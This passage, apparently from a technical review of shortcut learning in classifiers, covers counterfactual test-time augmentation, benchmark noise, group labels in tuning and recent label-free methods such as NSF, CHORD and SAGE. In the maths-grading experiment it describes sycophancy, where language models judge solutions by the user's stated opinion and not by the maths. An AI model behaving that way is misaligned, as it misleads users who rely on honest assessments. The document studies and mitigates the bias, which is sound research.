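- **Shortcut strength.** They measure how far the log-odds move, on average, between the two shortcut values that differ most. If the shift is below 0.5, the choice of weights hardly matters. In the biography example the shift is 5.9, and it would fall below 0.5 only if the 95% association weakened to about 56%.
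- **Weight collapse.** If the median weight on one shortcut value exceeds 0.8, the editor may be producing more natural text for that value. A similar check compares the two values that differ most.
- **Alignment.** Inputs that look more like class 1 should give more weight to the shortcut value associated with class 1. The test requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5.

Weights that pass can still be wrong, and the collapse test can reject good ones. If nearly all the biographies in a batch describe attorneys, "man" should have a large weight in most of them. The researchers suggest a higher threshold when the classes are unbalanced, which requires some idea of how common each class is.

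### Results on maths solutions and biographies

Matton and colleagues tested CTTA on six open-weight language models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. One task was to grade 2,600 solutions to maths problems, half of them correct. Each solution ended with a sentence saying that the user thought it was correct, thought it was incorrect, or was unsure. A model that relies on this sentence is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with the user regardless of the maths. The other task was to classify 582 biographies as those of attorneys or paralegals, with gender as the shortcut.

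In training, 95% of the incorrect solutions came with the opinion "incorrect", compared with 5% of the correct ones. The biographies had the 95% association described above. Both associations reversed at test time. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six models. "All tokens" means fine-tuning trained the model to predict the input as well as the answer, and "answer only" means it trained the model to predict only the answer.

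| Method | Maths, all tokens | Maths, answer only | Occupation, all tokens | Occupation, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.271 | 0.378 |
| CTTA, equal weights | 0.700 | 0.676 | 0.913 | 0.945 |
| CTTA, likelihood weights | 0.745 | 0.654 | 0.930 | 0.814 |
| CTTA, weights chosen by the tests | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.930 | 0.945 |
| Training on balanced data, no edits | 0.688 | 0.791 | 0.938 | 0.945 |

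Without edits, the maths models ranked most incorrect solutions above correct ones because they followed the opinion. The likelihood weights helped after all-token fine-tuning, which teaches the model how common each kind of text is, but hurt after answer-only fine-tuning, which doesn't. The tests selected equal weights for every model trained on answers only, without using any information about how the models had been trained.

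CTTA beat balanced training on maths with all-token fine-tuning, but that baseline is weak. Balanced training with answer-only fine-tuning reached 0.791, which no version of CTTA matched when the shortcut strength was 95%. Editing errors can't explain the gap, because replacing an opinion sentence is an exact edit. With a 75% shortcut and answer-only fine-tuning, CTTA with equal weights reached 0.796, about the same as balanced training. A model trained with a very strong shortcut probably learns less about the maths, and averaging its predictions can't make up for that.

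In the maths training data, the opinions "unsure" and "correct" each accompanied 47.5% of the correct solutions and 2.5% of the incorrect ones, so two of the three edits push the prediction towards "correct". By the formula, a solution with only a 13% chance of being correct would get an equal-weight average of 50%. This poor calibration may be why equal weights gave an accuracy of only 51.9% after all-token fine-tuning, despite an AUROC of 0.700. Editing every opinion to "unsure" is not a neutral choice, and it gave the same AUROC with a much larger calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies), 0.447 compared with 0.153.

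Without fine-tuning, equal weights raised AUROC from 0.113 to 0.609 on maths and from 0.762 to 0.792 on occupation. Cotta and Maddison's method reached 0.552 and 0.777.

On test data with the same association as the training data, the all-token maths models had an AUROC of 0.961 without edits and 0.725 with CTTA.

### When the editor makes mistakes

The proofs assume a perfect editor, and the experiments tested an imperfect one under favourable conditions. For the biographies, Claude Opus changed names, pronouns and other signs of gender. Claude Sonnet checked the results, and the researchers discarded edits that still failed after one correction. They kept a paralegal's biography only if the editor could rewrite it as a man's, as a woman's and without gender, so the test set left out the paralegal biographies that were hardest to edit.

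Most of the test biographies had also been edited. The reversed test needed 276 male paralegals and 276 female attorneys, but the original texts included only 48 of each, so the same editing process must have produced at least 456 of the 582 biographies. A biography that the editor has already changed may be easier to change back than an original one is to change.

Editing a text to change the shortcut can change other features too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured how reward models, which score the answers of language models, respond to attributes such as sentiment. When they asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text, it nearly always corrected typing errors as well. Comparing the original with its rewrite would therefore have measured the effect of the corrections too. Instead, they rewrote each text, then rewrote the result to restore the original sentiment,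 and compared the two rewrites, which both contain the corrections.

This cancels the unwanted changes on average if they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to that of the sentiment. It wouldn't help if an unwanted change affected the label. For example, if an editor removes a user's opinion from a maths solution and also corrects an arithmetic error, every later version contains a correct solution, although the original was wrong.

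An editor can also leave traces of the old value. Language models seem to be worse at removing an attribute than at adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated direct rewrites 9.38 out of 10 for adding an attribute and 7.97 for removing one. A more guided procedure raised the removal score to 9.32. Because GPT-5-mini is also a language model, it may miss the same subtle traces as the editor.

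Partial edits may be useful in training. In a simulation with eight shortcut values, Feder and colleagues moved the shortcut only about a fifth of the way to its new value, and augmentation still beat reweighting when the shortcut was strongly associated with the label. But these edits did not change the intended feature, so the result is weak evidence about edits that damage it.

Another mistake is to consider only the most likely reading of a text. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, give the example of predicting whether a review is helpful, with the writer's opinion of the product as the shortcut. A positive tone usually comes from a sincere writer who likes the product, but it can also come from a sarcastic writer who dislikes it. Reversing the writer's opinion would make the sincere review negative in tone but the sarcastic one neutral.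 Edits based only on the sincere reading never include the neutral version, so a model trained on them could still treat neutral reviews differently. Mouli and colleagues recommend generating edits for every likely reading.

Some shortcuts are hard to edit. A scanner can affect the contrast, noise and sharpness of an entire X-ray, so there is no separate part to replace. A generator could learn to imitate another scanner, but it might blur the signs of disease or add signs that the patient doesn't have. Masking part of an image is simpler, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* that masking can destroy the image's meaning and make it look unnatural.

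### The labels saved and the calls added

CTTA needs no training labels, no shortcut labels and no access to the model's weights. The user has to know the shortcut and its values, and needs some unlabelled inputs if the tests choose the weights. The likelihood weights also need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Equal weights need only the predicted class probabilities.

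Changing the shortcut at prediction time requires one model call per shortcut value for each input, plus the edits. With two values, classifying a million biographies would take two million calls and at least a million rewrites by a model good enough to make them. Five shortcuts with two values each have 32 combinations, so each input would need 32 calls. Augmenting the training data takes more work at the start, but the finished classifier needs only one call per input.

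## How the methods are tested, and which labels the tests use

A method that trains without shortcut labels still needs some for evaluation, because measuring accuracy on waterbirds on land requires knowing which test photographs show them. Many researchers also use such labels to choose a method's settings or decide when to stop training, yet describe the method as needing no group labels. Labels used this way also add to the cost of annotation.

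### Two tests that can rank models differently

Most papers report worst-group accuracy. Makar and colleagues, like others who start from a causal graph, instead measure performance on several test sets, each with a different association between label and shortcut.

Suppose the two types of bird are equally common and a share $q$ of each type appears on its usual background. A model's accuracy is then

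$$A(q)=q\,A_{\text{match}}+(1-q)\,A_{\text{mismatch}},$$

where $A_{\text{match}}$ is the average accuracy of the two groups in which bird and background match, and $A_{\text{mismatch}}$ is the average of the other two. Plotted against $q$, accuracy is a straight line. Here are two invented models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 80% | 92% |
| Waterbirds on land | 80% | 83% |
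| Landbirds on land | 98% | 92% |
| Landbirds on water | 98% | 83% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 80% | 83% |
| Accuracy if every bird matches its background | 89% | 92% |
| Accuracy if no bird does | 89% | 83% |

Model B has the higher worst-group accuracy, although it uses the background and Model A doesn't. Model A's accuracy is 89% however often birds match their backgrounds, and it is higher than Model B's whenever fewer than two thirds do. A developer who expects the association between bird and background to change would prefer Model A, while one who needs acceptable accuracy in every group would prefer Model B.

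Model A may do poorly only because its threshold is badly placed, so that it predicts "landbird" too readily. Moving the threshold would raise its worst-group accuracy without changing its AUROC, which depends only on how a model ranks the examples. A method can therefore gain worst-group accuracy by treating the classes more evenly, without relying less on the shortcut. Zheng and colleagues measured something close to this when they switched off the part of NeuronTune that suppresses suspicious units, leaving only the refitting of the last layer on batches with equal numbers from each class. Worst-group accuracy was still 82.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 72.6% for ERM, but only 53.9% on CelebA, compared with 47.2% for ERM.

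Testing over a range of associations doesn't save any annotation, since building each test set requires the shortcut's value for every example in it.

### How much of a difference is noise

An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ examples has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The smallest test groups in the common benchmarks are small enough for this error to matter. The group sizes below come from Zheng and colleagues and from *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026), and the accuracies are typical of good recent methods.

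| Benchmark | Smallest test group | Examples | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on either background | 642 each | 90% | 1.2 points | ±2.3 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 180 | 90% | 2.2 points | ±4.4 |
| MetaShift | Cats on shelves | 201 | 80% | 2.8 points | ±5.5 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment with a negation word | 886 | 75% | 1.5 points | ±2.9 |

On CelebA, one photograph changes the accuracy by 0.56 points. The published accuracies of four methods, 88.3%, 88.8%, 88.9% and 89.1%, therefore differ by the equivalent of less than two photographs. The gap between any of them and ERM's 47.2% is far too large to be noise.

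The spreads that papers report usually leave out sampling error. Luo and colleagues report 85.7% on CelebA with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three runs. All three runs were tested on the same 180 blond men, so the 0.3 reflects variation in training. The sampling error at that accuracy is 2.6 points.

Comparing two models on the same photographs removes some of the noise, since the photographs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose only the first model is right on ten of the blond men, and only the second is right on six. The first model then leads by 2.2 points, with a standard error of 2.2 points. If the two accuracies came from separate samples of 180, the standard error would be about 3.2 points. Calculating the smaller figure requires each model's prediction for each photograph, so a reader can't do it from the published accuracies alone.

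Taking a minimum also biases the estimate downward. If a model's true accuracy were 90% on both groups of waterbirds, the lower of the two measured accuracies would average about 89.3%. The bias grows as groups become smaller and more numerous.

### Group labels that enter through tuning

*Just Train Twice* is the standard example of a method that trains without group labels but uses them for tuning. Its user must choose how long to train the first model and how much extra weight to give the examples that model misclassifies. In the original 2021 experiments, the researchers chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires a group label for every validation image. Other researchers have since reported results without those labels.

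| How the settings were chosen | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy on the validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Worst-class accuracy on the validation set | 84.2% | 52.3% |
| No validation group labels, as listed by Luo and colleagues | – | 40.6% |
| ERM, for comparison | 72.6% | 47.2% |

Worst-class accuracy is the lower of the two classes' accuracies, so calculating it requires only class labels. On CelebA, choosing the settings this way removes most of the method's advantage over ERM, and the 40.6% is lower than ERM's result. Learning from failures, a similar method, fell from 77.2% to 24.4% on CelebA in the comparison by Luo and colleagues.

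Validating without background labels hardly hurts results on Waterbirds because half of the 266 waterbirds in its validation set are on land, compared with 5% in training. If a model is right on 95% of waterbirds on water and 65% of those on land, its accuracy on the waterbird class is 80% on that set, which is low enough to reveal the shortcut. With the training proportions, it would be 93.5%. CelebA's validation set is much like its training set, and only 6% of its blond people are men, so a model could fail on more than half of these men and still have an accuracy above 90% on the blond class.

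Two large comparisons reached different conclusions about how much group labels matter for tuning. Idrissi and colleagues (2021) found that group labels matter most for choosing a model and much less for training it. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that worst-class accuracy was a surprisingly effective replacement for group labels in choosing a model. The results for *Just Train Twice* suggest that the importance of these labels depends on the method and the dataset. NeuronTune scored 91.8% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA when Zheng and colleagues chose its settings by worst-class accuracy, almost the same as with its own selection rule.

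Papers disagree about which methods use validation labels. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists *Just Train Twice* as using no group labels, with scores of 86.7% and 81.1%. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same two first authors, lists the same scores as the result of tuning on group-labelled validation data. A reader who relied on the first table would conclude that *Just Train Twice* reaches 81.1% on CelebA without any group labels.

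The validation images can help a method even when nobody labels their backgrounds. NeuronTune uses the validation set to find suspicious units. When Zheng and colleagues used the training images instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.2% to 78.0% on Waterbirds and from 83.1% to 58.5% on CelebA. The balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set could explain part of the first drop, but not the drop on CelebA, where the training and validation sets have similar group proportions. A more likely reason for the CelebA drop is that the network had already fitted its training images, so its few remaining mistakes on them were a poor guide to how it fails on new ones.

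### Recent methods without shortcut labels

Four methods from 2025 and 2026 reportedly match methods that use group labels. All the results below come from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, but the methods use the validation images differently.

| Method | Shortcut labels | Use of the validation images | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | Tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% |
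| Deep feature reweighting | Validation set | Refitting the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| NeuronTune | None | Finding units to suppress | 92.2% | 83.1% |
| NeuronTune, second version | None | Half for finding units, half for refitting | 92.5% | 87.3% |
| NSF | None | Fitting the correction | 91.1% | 84.3% |
| SAGE | None | None | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| CHORD | None | Every step after ERM training | 93.1% | 89.1% |

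*Let Samples Speak* introduces NSF, and CHORD is its successor. NSF averages an ERM network's representations within each class. If an example is closer to another class's average than to its own, NSF treats it as a probable minority example. A waterbird on land, for instance, may be closer to the average landbird. NSF then rescales each coordinate of the representation to pull the probable minority and the rest of the class towards the midpoint between their averages. It then retrains the last layer on equal numbers of majority examples and of the minority examples that the rescaling moved back to their own class.

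CHORD uses six pretrained image encoders, in addition to the network it is correcting, to select possible outliers in each class. It then tests each encoder's selections in the representation of the network being corrected. On CelebA, adding the encoders raised worst-group accuracy from 84.3% with that network alone to 89.1%. When Li and colleagues replaced the encoders' selections with random sets of the same size, accuracy fell to 75.3%, so the encoders supply useful information.

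SAGE clusters the training images of each class by their CLIP representations and fine-tunes an image generator to produce images typical of each cluster. It adds generated images from the rare clusters to the training set, then refits the last layer on generated images spread evenly over the clusters. Most of the gain comes from this refitting. Adding the generated training images without refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 77.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 49.8% on CelebA.

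SAGE is the only one of the four that leaves the validation set alone, so it is the closest to what a practitioner without a balanced sample could do. However, someone without group labels would have no obvious way to choose some settings, such as the number of generated images per cluster. When Luo and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ordinary ERM network on 8, 12 or 16 images per cluster, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.1%, 88.6% and 85.9%, respectively.

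SAGE also reached 79.1% worst-group accuracy on MetaShift, compared with 72.8% for deep feature reweighting, but this does not show that SAGE can replace shortcut labels. Each background in the training set appears with only cats or only dogs, and every validation and test animal is on a shelf. Background labels therefore give no information beyond the class labels in any of the three sets, and worst-group accuracy is the lower of the accuracies on cats and dogs.

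### Whether annotation still pays

The closest comparison is between CHORD and deep feature reweighting. Both refit the last layer of the same kind of network on the same validation images, but only deep feature reweighting uses shortcut labels for those images. Their scores differ by 0.2 points on Waterbirds and 0.8 on CelebA, both within sampling error. On these two benchmarks, labelling the shortcut in the validation images therefore brings no measurable benefit over the best recent method without those labels. Unlike deep feature reweighting, however, CHORD also uses six other pretrained encoders.

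Group labels may still help on other datasets. On MultiNLI, Group DRO with all the labels scored 77.7% and CHORD 75.3%, a difference only slightly larger than its standard error. On a chest X-ray task from CheXpert, worst-group accuracy was 31.2% for ERM, 60.4% for *Just Train Twice*, 70.2% for NSF, 71.4% for CHORD and 74.5% for Group DRO. Without group labels, CHORD was about three points below Group DRO but forty above ERM. CHORD lowered average accuracy from 89.8% to 81.6%, and Group DRO lowered it to 78.9%.

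The wide margin by which methods without labels appear to lead on CivilComments is unreliable. CHORD scores 80.5% against 70.1% for deep feature reweighting, but Zheng and colleagues list deep feature reweighting at 81.8%. They merge all eight identities into one attribute, which makes four large groups. The 70.1% figure probably comes from treating each identity separately, which gives smaller groups and a lower minimum across groups.

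Lin and colleagues showed that inputs and class labels alone cannot identify the shortcut, and this still applies to methods without shortcut labels. NSF and CHORD assume that the examples closest to another class are there because of the shortcut. To check whether CHORD had been fitted too closely to one task, Li and colleagues swapped the roles of hair colour and sex on CelebA. Without retuning, worst-group accuracy for predicting sex rose from 87.2% to 96.0%. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on one particular cue, but the test is easier than the one Lin and colleagues describe, because the swap changes the class labels, which indicate the feature to predict.

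### Whether the annotated attribute is the shortcut

Worst-group accuracy measures reliance on the attribute that someone chose to record. A network may rely on a different one, and Li and colleagues note that which one it uses can depend on its architecture or even its random starting weights. So a model could do well on the benchmark while still relying on another shortcut, as the UrbanCars networks did after training with only one of the two shortcut labels.

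One remedy is to score the same model under several definitions of the groups. Li and colleagues did this with CREMA-D, a collection of acted speech where the task is to recognise the speaker's emotion. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Each figure in the Group DRO column comes from a separate model, trained with the same labels used to test it.

| Groups combine emotion with | ERM | Group DRO | CHORD |
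|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 62.0% | 59.4% | 66.7% |
| Race, in two categories | 61.5% | 57.9% | 69.6% |
| Age, in two categories | 62.5% | 64.2% | 69.4% |
| Age, in four categories | 52.6% | 57.9% | 64.5% |
| Sex and race | 59.5% | 56.7% | 64.9% |

CHORD did best under all five definitions. Group DRO did worse than ERM under three of them, even with the matching labels. This may be because sex and race were not shortcuts here, so balancing them had little to correct. It could just as well be because Li and colleagues trained each Group DRO model only once and did not tune it.

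The groups also seem to be very small. The unrounded figures in the last row, 59.46% for ERM and 64.86% for CHORD, match 22 and 24 correct answers out of 37. If the worst group has 37 recordings, the standard error is about eight points, and CHORD classified two more recordings correctly than ERM in that row.

Low accuracy in a group doesn't prove that a classifier relies on a shortcut. Some actors may express fear less clearly than others, and a classifier that used only the right features would then do worse on their recordings. An accuracy gap between backgrounds in Waterbirds is easier to interpret, because the backgrounds were assigned independently of how each bird looks.

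Researchers sometimes use heat maps to check which part of an image a network relies on, but these can be confusing too. On CelebA, Zheng and colleagues found that the units NeuronTune suppresses mostly respond to the face, and suppressing them makes sense when the task is to recognise blond hair. Li and colleagues present heat maps that highlight the hair for an ERM network and the face for a corrected one, and take this as a sign that NSF removed the known bias. That would be right if the network predicted sex, a task they also tried, but a network that recognises blond hair should rely on the hair.

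Another kind of test uses no attribute labels. Zheng and colleagues trained a smaller network on nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs and tested it on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs selected because they are hard for standard classifiers. NeuronTune raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.9% to 37.3%. Without attribute labels, however, it is impossible to tell which shortcut the network had stopped using, or whether shortcuts were what made the images hard.

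### Planted correlations

Researchers often create the association between shortcut and label themselves, as with the pasted backgrounds in Waterbirds. This gives them exact shortcut labels and lets them vary the association. It also tends to produce one strong shortcut with a few distinct values, while real data may contain several weak shortcuts that overlap.

The choice of dataset can change which method looks best. Luo and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ERM network on real validation images balanced by hand, then on generated images balanced by cluster. On Waterbirds, the real images did slightly better, with 89.7% compared with 88.6%. On CelebA, where the association is natural, the generated images did better, with 82.6% compared with 62.8%. They suggest that balancing men and women still leaves a few visual types dominating each group, while balancing many clusters spreads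 the examples more evenly. But part of the CelebA gap comes from a weak baseline, because they used a single balanced sample without the usual regularisation. Deep feature reweighting normally reaches about 88% on CelebA.

A strong association also makes minority examples easier to find. In a simplified model, Li and colleagues let the intended feature take the values 1 and −1 and the shortcut the values $B$ and $-B$, where the two agree in a share $\rho$ of the examples. Every minority example then lies closer to the average of the wrong class exactly when

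$$(2\rho-1)B^2>1.$$

If the association is 95%, the shortcut needs to be only slightly stronger than the intended feature ($B>1.05$) for NSF to find minority examples. At 75%, it must be 41% stronger. Below these thresholds, NSF finds no minority examples and has nothing to correct, although an ERM network could still be using the shortcut. Li and colleagues acknowledge that weaker biases may limit the method. A developer who labelled the shortcut could find the minority examples at any strength.
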